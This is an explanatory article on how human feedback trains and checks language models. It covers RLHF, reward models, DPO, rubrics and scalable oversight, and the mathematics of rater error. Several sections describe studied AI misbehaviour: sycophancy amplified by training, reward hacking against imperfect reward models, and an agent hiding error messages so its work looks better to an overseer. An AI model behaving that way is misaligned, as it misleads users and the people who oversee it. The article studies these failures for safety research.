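# Human correction of AI systems, and whether models can evaluate human reasoning

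## How human judgements are used to train and check AI systems

Human feedback is any human judgement that a developer uses to train or check an AI model. It can be an example answer, a comparison between two answers, a rating, a critique or a correction. Developers of large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, depend on it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and then to test how good the assistant is.

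A language model is first trained to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. A model with only this training continues whatever someone types. After a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. The prediction task favours likely continuations whether or not they are helpful, so people have to judge which ones are helpful.

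A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps to raise or lower a measured quantity. Developers must therefore convert human judgements into such a quantity before the judgements can change the model. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Training on feedback shifts those probabilities.

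### Forms of feedback

The most direct form of human judgement is an example answer. In supervised fine-tuning, a person writes the response the model should have given, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each successive word of it. The example provides one complete good answer, but it carries no information about the answers the model would have produced on its own, and it is limited by the writer's ability.

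Comparing two answers requires less of people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's reactions to several models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The person preferred the second answer, and only that preference enters the training data. The second answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these qualities led to the preference. Only a large number of other comparisons can separate them. The comparison would still have produced a winner if both answers had been wrong.

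Ratings score each answer separately, so they can show that every answer is bad, but one rater's 5 may be another's 6. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used ratings mainly to check models. Their raters scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response invented facts or broke an explicit instruction.

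Written corrections carry the most information, since they can locate a fault and explain it. They are also the hardest to convert into a numerical training signal, so developers usually turn them into one of the other forms. They can use the corrected answer as an example for the model to imitate, or pair it with the original and mark the correction as the better answer. Developers can also put the criticism into the prompt and have the model try again, which may improve that one answer but doesn't change the model's parameters.

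### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way of training on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, it receives a number for how well it did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a video game, that number can be the game's score, but nobody knows how to write a scoring rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

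In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) proposed learning the reward from human judgements. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program. They picked the better clip in each pair, typically in three to five seconds. A separate model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Most of the tasks could be learned with between half an hour and five hours of human time, with people judging less than 1% of the system's behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. The researchers used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains. They also stressed that the method suits tasks that people cannot demonstrate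 but can recognise when done well.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the recipe to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, with about 40 contractors they had chosen through a screening test. Later descriptions of RLHF mostly follow their three-step pipeline.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. This produced a starting model that behaved roughly like an assistant.

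For the second step the raters ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts. They saw between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers then fitted a reward model: a language model with its last layer removed, so that it outputs a single score for a prompt and response instead of more text. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

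P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 1 / (1 + 0.368) or about 73% when they differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose that, early in training, the Ramaphosa answer scores 1 point below the Zuma answer. The formula then gives only a 27% chance that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. If the person did prefer it, training raises its score relative to the other, with an adjustment proportional to the shortfall, 0.73. If the Ramaphosa answer had already been 1 point ahead, the shortfall would have been 0.27. Judgements the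 model gave a low probability therefore change it most. That is sensible when the rater is right, but a rater's slip on an easy question also has a low probability and changes the model just as much. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. When the scores are 5 points apart, this assumption raises the predicted chance that the rater picks the lower-scoring answer from 0.7% to about 5.6%.

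The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a high score means that an answer is better than the alternatives, not that it is good. The formula also assumes that all raters share a single scale of quality. Liu and colleagues point out that real raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the reward model. In the OpenAI study, raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of raters whose judgements they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other raters with 69.6% accuracy. They thus predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice would. Ouyang and colleagues say that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not "human values" in any broader sense.

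In the third step the policy writes responses to new prompts (about 31,000 in this study, without any human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation makes high-scoring responses more probable. Nobody reads most of these responses. The reward model stands in for the raters, and it learned from answers that resembled the starting model's. Further away, its scores are extrapolations, and the policy can drift towards odd responses that score well for bad reasons. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity that training maximises is the average, over prompts and the policy's responses, of

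r(response) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The average of that logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With β set to 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable as it was in the starting model loses 0.23 points of reward, so the change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the response well enough. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model and wastes some of the feedback, while a small β leaves more room for the policy to shift toward responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The penalty limits how far the policy can move to exploit those mistakes but doesn't correct them. Fresh comparisons on the new policy's output help more directly, so developers can repeat the second and third steps.

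Raters preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. Training therefore gave raters more of what they liked, but their preferences don't show that the answers were right. The fine-tuned models did make up information about half as often as the original (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what the source contains.

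*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter method, DPO, that skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any reward and any β, the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each response its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The reward therefore equals β times the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability, plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves only policies, so each human comparison can adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO is much simpler to run, but it keeps the assumption of a single scale of quality. According to Liu and colleagues, an explicit reward model can still do better where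 comparisons are scarce or that assumption fails.

### AI feedback, rubrics and automatic checks

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers have looked for substitutes since soon after the method became established. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the developer Anthropic, replaced human labels for harmfulness with judgements by a model, known as AI feedback. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of written principles, the constitution. It then compares pairs of answers against those principles, and these comparisons replace the raters' comparisons used in RLHF. People still judged helpfulness, but for harmfulness they wrote the principles instead of making thousands of individual judgements.

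A second substitute is the verifiable reward, which can be used where a program can check an answer, for instance against the known solution of a mathematics problem or by running tests on code. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but are opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. Even with verifiable rewards, somebody has to decide what else to reward, such as style or brevity.

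A rubric is a structured set of criteria for a particular prompt, each naming one aspect of quality such as factual correctness or tone (*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026). A model checks a response against each criterion, and the results add up to a reward. This makes the reasons for a score visible, which a bare comparison does not. But *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that rubrics make training depend strongly on the quality of the model that does the checking. Human preferences can also shape the rubrics themselves. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model learns to write rubrics and is rewarded when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected.

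By 2025 and 2026, the leading developers were combining all of these methods. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists human preference data alongside verifiable rewards and model-generated rewards, and describes using the model itself to help with quality control of the training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) adds theorem-proving data and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes training towards the values in the company's published constitution and paying crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data of GPT-5.6, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes changes to the grading during reinforcement learning among the model's alignment improvements.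 These descriptions give no quantities, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a current model's behaviour comes from human judgement.

The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following. For science and mathematics, a model verified the answers, which gave results 2% better on average than a simple matching program. For open-ended requests, a model trained on preference pairs compared each response with a fixed reference answer. For research reports, another model marked each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The loss function for the preference pairs was close to the one in the original reward models, which used the Bradley-Terry formula.

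The Chinese developer DeepSeek went further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), dropping the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the model being trained also acts as the judge, using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek reports robust scoring with minimal human annotation. However, a model with a blind spot when writing answers probably has the same one when judging them. Finding out whether this happens often requires some standard outside the model.

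### The supervision problem

All these methods need someone who can tell a better answer from a worse one. This was easy for the backflip, which people could recognise but not demonstrate. Much of the appeal of RLHF is that it can use people's judgement of behaviour they cannot produce themselves.

As models improve, their work becomes harder for human raters to check. A rater with a few minutes cannot check a change to a program that runs to thousands of lines, or a proof in a field she has never studied, and a well-written argument for a false conclusion may be even harder to check. She will then judge by what she can see, such as fluency, confidence, apparent thoroughness or agreement with her own view. Training makes the model more likely to produce whatever she rewards. If that includes answers that look right but are wrong, the model will produce more of them. This is one route to sycophancy,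 a model's tendency to endorse what the user says or wants when it is wrong. Raters' random errors tend to average out over many comparisons, but the reward model learns errors that follow a pattern.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise a system that is better than they are at the task. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) described the problem and proposed a way to study it before such systems existed. Researchers pick tasks at which specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current models fail. The non-specialists then use the method being tested to try to get correct answers from the unreliable model, and researchers check the results against the specialists' answers. In a first trial, participants simply chatted with the model while answering exam questions and reading comprehension questions under time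 pressure. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. In more elaborate proposals, models write critiques for the judge, or two models debate each other.

Some work can be checked without human judgement, and the clearest case is a formal proof. In the programming language Lean, a person or a model writes out a theorem and its proof in full formal detail, and a small trusted program confirms that each step follows by the rules of logic. Anthropic has released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days, working largely autonomously. Because the program checked every step, people can know the proof is valid without reading it.

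A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. In Fermat's Last Theorem, a, b and c are positive whole numbers, and aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Without the word "positive" the theorem is false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Including two conditions that contradict each other is a more dangerous mistake, because the statement then becomes provable in a few lines and Lean accepts a proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem. Fermat's theorem is quick to check because its statement fits on one line. Other theorems rest on pages of definitions, and it takes an expert to tell whether any of them differ subtly from what mathematicians intend. Software tests leave more room for error because they cover only the cases someone thought to include. Most of what people ask models to do, such as judging whether a research plan is promising or a summary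 is fair, has no formal version to check.

### Two questions and five kinds of evidence

People and models can each judge the other, which raises two separate questions. The first is whether people can judge models well enough for their comparisons and corrections to be worth training on, which depends on how often raters are right and how harmful their errors are. The second is whether models can tell good human reasoning from bad in a student's proof, a referee's objection or a rater's written correction. This second question has become practical now that models grade answers during training. A model that could reliably spot a rater's mistakes would be useful on the tasks where the rater is weak.

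Whether people can correct a model and whether the model can evaluate human reasoning are separate questions. A model may write proofs that no rater can follow and still miss the flaw in someone else's proof. Agreement between a model and its raters is only weak evidence that either judges well, because a model trained on human feedback has learned what raters approve of and will tend to approve of it too.

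Research on either question needs ground truth, the answer that a study treats as correct when it scores a judge. A disagreement between a person and a model shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one, and when they agree they may both be wrong. Christiano and colleagues could get ground truth easily because many of their tasks had a built-in score, which they hid from the learning system and used afterwards to see how much it had learned from people. Ground truth has been harder to get in later studies, and the evidence falls into five kinds, each with a different source of it.

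In mathematical work, theorists assume a true reward, or a rater with a given rate and pattern of error, and derive what training would do, so their conclusions hold only as far as those assumptions do. Experiments with human judges use questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges don't, which excludes the unsettled questions that the worry is about. Researchers can run thousands of trials cheaply by using weaker models in place of people, but they still need known answers to tell whether a weak supervisor helped. They also need to show why people would err in the same way as the weaker model.

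Tests of models against expert marks treat the experts as the ground truth. This is reasonable for a proof with a definite error, but much less so for judgements such as which of two research proposals is better. Experts disagree on such judgements, so a model's low score may partly reflect noise in the marks. Observing systems in use provides the most realistic tasks, but usually no ground truth at the time. The record shows only whether the user accepted or overrode an answer. Finding out whether the user was right requires a later independent review or a known outcome, and the cases where that is possible may not be typical.

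## What mathematics says about learning from mistaken feedback

Raters' random errors tend to cancel out and shared ones don't, and theorists have worked out what each kind does to the trained model.

### Random and shared errors

Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer answer A to answer B, but a quarter of the labels come from people who click at random. A's share of the votes falls to 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50%, or 72.5%. A still wins, and more votes make its win more certain. Random clicking moves every preference towards 50% but never past it, so the reward model still learns which answer is better, though it learns smaller differences between them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested how random labels affect a reward model's accuracy. With 25% of labels randomly corrupted, accuracy on a standard test was 80%, competitive with training on clean labels. With every label random, it was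 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Now suppose that A is correct, B is flattering, and each rater has a 60% chance of choosing B. Even if the raters' choices are statistically independent, B wins a majority of nine raters 73% of the time and a majority of 101 raters about 98% of the time, so collecting more votes makes the wrong result more likely. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning, showing that averaging over more runs of the policy reduces random variation in the training signal but leaves systematic error in the reward unchanged. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis to audit and have no data on it yet.

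Raters who slip on the same questions also provide less information than their number suggests. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models that judged how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows or contradicts. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. Their majority matched the majority of 100 human annotators on 72% of items, against about 94% if the models had erred independently. Models trained on much the same text may well share more blind spots than people do, so the figure doesn't carry over to human raters.

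*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) shows that studying raters' votes can only partly reveal a bias they share. In its model, each rater adds a personal bonus to the score of any answer with some attribute, such as length. Suppose three raters add 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points for long answers. They would cast the same votes if their bonuses were −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and long answers really were 1 point better. If the raters' comparisons overlap enough, the votes determine the differences between their bonuses but never the average, so somebody has to decide on other grounds how much length should count.

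Ferrara and colleagues also gave 60 simulated raters a bias towards answers signed with certain names. The bonus for these names averaged about 1 point, enough to turn an even choice into one of roughly 70 to 30. Ordinary DPO training took a policy from using the favoured kind of name half the time to using it 96% of the time. Their corrected method removed 81% to 95% of the shift, but only because they had specified which attribute to correct for.

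### How optimisation amplifies agreement

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a shared error is harmless if it adds the same amount to every answer's score. It does damage when it favours a particular behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the condition for sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief, such as that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and measure the probability that the policy's answer endorses it.

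They start from the formula behind DPO, which gives the policy that maximises RLHF's penalised objective:

new probability = starting probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the reward, Z is the rescaling factor, and β is the inverse of the penalty coefficient in the previous section, so a large β now means strong optimisation.

Let g be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Theorem 1 states that training changes the average of g by exactly

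Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting model's responses, is positive exactly when responses with the behaviour have a higher average weight e^(βr) than the rest. The behaviour becomes more common in exactly these cases, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

Suppose 40% of the starting model's answers to a prompt agree with the user's false belief and the rest correct it. Agreeing answers get a reward of 1 and corrections get 0.5. With β = 2, each agreeing answer has a weight of e², about 7.39, and each correction has a weight of e¹, about 2.72. The share of agreeing answers rises to 0.4 × 7.39 / (0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 × 2.72), or about 64%. With β = 4, it rises to about 83%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, so a fairly mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

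The starting rate matters too. If only 1% of the starting answers agree, the same rewards raise agreement to about 7% at β = 4 and, by Shapira and colleagues' formula, to about 60% at β = 10. Their inference that amplification practically disappears when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge is therefore true under moderate pressure, but not at β = 10.

When optimisation is weak (β is small), e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the condition simplifies to the mean-gap condition, under which agreement grows if agreeing answers earn more on average than corrections do. Under strong optimisation, the averages can point in the wrong direction because the highest-scoring answers receive most of the weight. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, nine corrections in ten earn 0, and the tenth is exceptionally clear and earns 3, so that corrections average 0.3. Starting from 40%, agreement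 rises to 45% at β = 0.5, consistent with the mean-gap condition, but falls to 11% at β = 2. Conversely, a few unusually appealing sycophantic answers could make agreement rise under strong optimisation even when corrections earn more on average.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues prove a matching result for this method, in which the weight depends on an answer's rank among the starting model's answers. In the example above, the selected answer agrees unless all N candidates are corrections. Agreement rises from 40% to 64% (1 − 0.6²) with two candidates and to 87% with four.

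### How raters' bias enters the reward

Optimisation amplifies an existing reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers, which Shapira and colleagues trace to raters' comparisons of the two. For each pair of answers, they calculate log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one, and then average the results. When the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices, this average equals the mean reward gap, so its sign determines whether weak optimisation increases sycophancy.

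The average log-odds can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is absurd. They prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall. Yet the average log-odds is about −0.09, because the strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the others, and the learned reward slightly favours correction. When the Bradley-Terry model fits badly, the fitted reward gap can even have the opposite sign to the raters' bias. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the bias is 0.32 and the gap is −0.07. They also show that the signs must match when the bias is large compared with the error of the fit.

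Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they hold the same false belief. In real comparison data, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a preference for answers that match the user's views, and OpenAI partly blamed user feedback signals when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias towards agreement is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they didn't test this. Balancing the topics in the training data wouldn't help much, since the same rater can reward agreement with users on both sides of a debate.

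They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

(1/β) × log(average e^(βr) of agreeing answers / average e^(βr) of corrections)

or zero if that is negative. In the 40% example it comes to 0.5 at any β. Both kinds of answer then earn 0.5, and agreement stays at 40%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model did, this one is closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced.

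The penalty leaves the original 40% in place, and it needs a detector of agreement that stays reliable while the policy is optimised against it. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, or the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. The developer can easily check a trivia question with a known answer, but questions that mislead the raters bring back the original problem of mistaken human judgment. Shapira and colleagues have not yet trained a model with the penalty to see whether the other benefits of RLHF survive.

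The theorems establish a mechanism and the conditions under which it operates, but finding out how often real reward models meet those conditions takes measurement. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct the mistake. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers supporting the user scored higher on average.

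They then applied best-of-N selection to a separate model's ordinary answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and fell on the others. The same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so part of this result follows from the mathematics. But the result also shows that a preference for or against agreement, measured on staged answers, carries over to another model's ordinary ones.

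The 30–40% figure is less reliable because the instructions to agree may have produced warmer or more confident prose, and the study didn't control for length or tone. The reward models had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and developers often use much larger ones. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these assumptions, which may weaken the predicted effect or add other errors.

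### Optimising too hard against an imperfect reward

Even if raters were always right, a reward model trained on a limited number of their comparisons would make mistakes. Selecting strongly for high scores makes these mistakes matter more. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the reward model is more likely to have overrated the top-scoring answer out of a thousand than an ordinary one.

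*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example. A model gives one of three answers:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would probably pass a casual check. Without selection, true quality averages 0.74. Best-of-4 raises it to 0.84, mostly by avoiding the mediocre answer. Best-of-100 lowers it to 0.47, because 100 samples nearly always include the rare bad answer, which the reward model scores highest. The average reward keeps rising as the number of samples grows.

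Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall in language models. Measuring it with people would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the rater. It labelled comparisons, smaller reward models learned from them, and the researchers then optimised against the small models while tracking the large one's "gold" score. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

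d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The score climbs until d reaches a/2b and then declines. The researchers fitted this curve on selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve. In their set-up the KL penalty acted much like stopping training early and gave no better gold score at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model.

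Purely random error in the scores wouldn't explain the fall. If reward equals true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise of equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Gao and colleagues show that noise of this kind shrinks the gain but never reverses it. For true quality to drop, the errors must be related to the answers that optimisation selects, or they must occasionally be enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are not vanishingly rare, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward within the KL penalty and be no more useful than the starting model. The reward models measured in the paper looked light-tailed, so this failure seems less likely for them, but other models may differ.

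Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible results of learning from imperfect feedback. True quality may keep improving, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. Nobody can tell from the reward scores alone which case applies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a very capable system that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective provably ends in catastrophe, while a system with suitably limited capabilities still does valuable work.

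More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Their experiments used from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, an increase that multiplies the square root of log M by only about 1.4. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and the trend held even when random noise had altered 33.6% of the labels.

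Both sets of experiments use the large reward model's scores as the ground truth, so the stand-in rater is right by definition. The experiments can therefore measure how far a learned reward differs from its rater, but not how far a human rater differs from the truth. Extra comparisons reduce only the first kind of error. If the raters share a bias towards agreement, the reward model will learn that bias more precisely from more of their comparisons.

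### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can also make mistakes because they don't see everything. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands and leave the user a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only the log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and scores the work by its expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the policy to maximise how good its work looks to such a rater.

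Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that a failed installation is worth −5 to the user, or −6 if the errors are hidden, since that makes the fault harder to repair. An untouched system is worth 0. A rater who sees an error message scores the work −5. A rater who sees an empty log, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, scores it 0.2 × (−6), or −1.2. The agent therefore gets a better score by hiding the error, even though this makes the outcome worse. It has this incentive unless the rater is more than 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better than the truly best policy would, and the rater overestimates it more.

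A suspicious rater can also teach the policy the wrong behavior. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the agent can choose to print a long log that the user would rather not read. Say a quiet success is worth 5 and one with a long log is worth 4. A rater who thinks an empty log has a 50% chance of meaning success scores it 2.5, so the policy learns to print the long log. This is overjustification, in which the policy does less valuable work so that the rater won't underestimate it. If the rater is instead 90% sure that an empty log means success, it scores 4.5. The policy can then learn to skip the installation, because skipping always leaves an empty log while trying might produce an error message.

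Theorem 4.5 generalises the examples, assuming that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If RLHF's best policy isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't best by RLHF's standard, then the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result also applies to DPO. It doesn't establish how often this mismatch arises with real logs and raters, though Wen and colleagues (2024) observed related behaviour in an experiment with human evaluators. The rater in the model also reasons better than most people, since she weighs her beliefs consistently and errs only through missing information.

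A developer who knows what raters believe when they see each log can sometimes infer the true reward from their votes. Under Theorem 5.2, the condition is that reward functions that rank outcomes differently must lead to different votes. The long-log example meets this condition, but the hidden-error example doesn't, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off. The developer can infer only an average value for those two cases, and hiding errors would still score higher under some of the reward functions that fit the votes.

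Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four small simulations where standard RLHF had failed. It led to the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck because the votes had left the reward ambiguous. They also prove that when the condition holds, a slightly wrong account of the rater's beliefs leads to only a slightly wrong reward. Even a rough account is hard to get, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody has beliefs about every detail of a computer's state.

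*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler precaution for some cases, which is to train the reward model on the rater's votes paired with only what the rater saw. Training on the full record would pair hidden errors with favourable votes and teach the model to reward those errors. A model trained only on what the rater saw might later score the full record as she would have if she had seen it, but so far that is a theoretical possibility.

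## Whether a model could in principle tell good human reasoning from bad

All the corrections for raters' mistakes described so far needed someone to say what the mistakes were. Ferrara and colleagues had to name the attribute that biased their raters, and Lang and colleagues had to assume that the developer knew what raters believed. A model that could find the mistakes by itself would be more useful, but finding mistakes can mean several tasks, and a model might succeed at one and fail at another.

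Suppose a shopper is choosing between two phone deals, each lasting two years. One has a "free" phone and costs $40 a month. The other costs $300 for the phone and $20 a month. She takes the free phone. A model might predict this choice just from having learned that shoppers like the word "free". Checking her reasoning is a different task. If she says she picked the cheaper deal, she is wrong, since hers costs $960 and the other costs $780. Inferring what she wants is a third task. She may have wanted the lowest total cost and got the sum wrong, or she may have been short of cash and glad not to pay $300 at once.

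Human feedback used for training is ambiguous in the same way. A rater who votes for a flattering answer may like flattery, or may want the truth and have been misled. A developer would want to train on the vote in the first case and correct it in the second, but the vote is the same in both.

### Why choices alone do not reveal goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot settle this kind of question from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality, biases and weakness of will. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume he already knows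 what she would do in every situation, so more watching can't help him.

Consider someone who eats cake every day and says each evening that she regrets it. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | Cake, and a good complaint afterwards | Takes what she likes best |
| Weak-willed fruit lover | Fruit | Gives in to whatever is in front of her |
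| Perfectly perverse cake hater | No cake and no complaining | Takes what she likes least |

All three accounts predict that she will eat cake tomorrow and regret it that evening. We can't use what she says to choose between them, because speech is also behaviour and each account can explain it.

Theorem 1 generalises this. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour, which proves the theorem.

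A small example shows why watching a person's choices doesn't help identify her goal. Suppose she loves either cake or fruit and chooses one on each of two days, which allows four patterns of choice. A planner assigns one pattern to each goal, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 planners. Four of them have her eat cake on both days if she loves cake, and four do if she loves fruit. An observer who thinks all 16 planners are equally likely therefore learns nothing about her goal from seeing her eat cake twice.

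Most of these planners are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that they can't be ruled out by preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do with absurd ones. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs its planner and reward function. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns any such program into a description of the person's behaviour. A few more instructions turn that description into a degenerate account, such as one in which she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. Degenerate accounts are therefore never much longer than the shortest account of any kind.

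A realistic account is probably much longer, since it has to specify how strong each bias is in different situations. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that a realistic account would be longer but leave this as a conjecture.

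"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that simplicity can't separate a reward function from its opposite. Reversing both the goals and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds little more than two minus signs to the program. Someone who eats cake could therefore be a cake lover who pursues what they want or a cake hater who pursues what they don't want.

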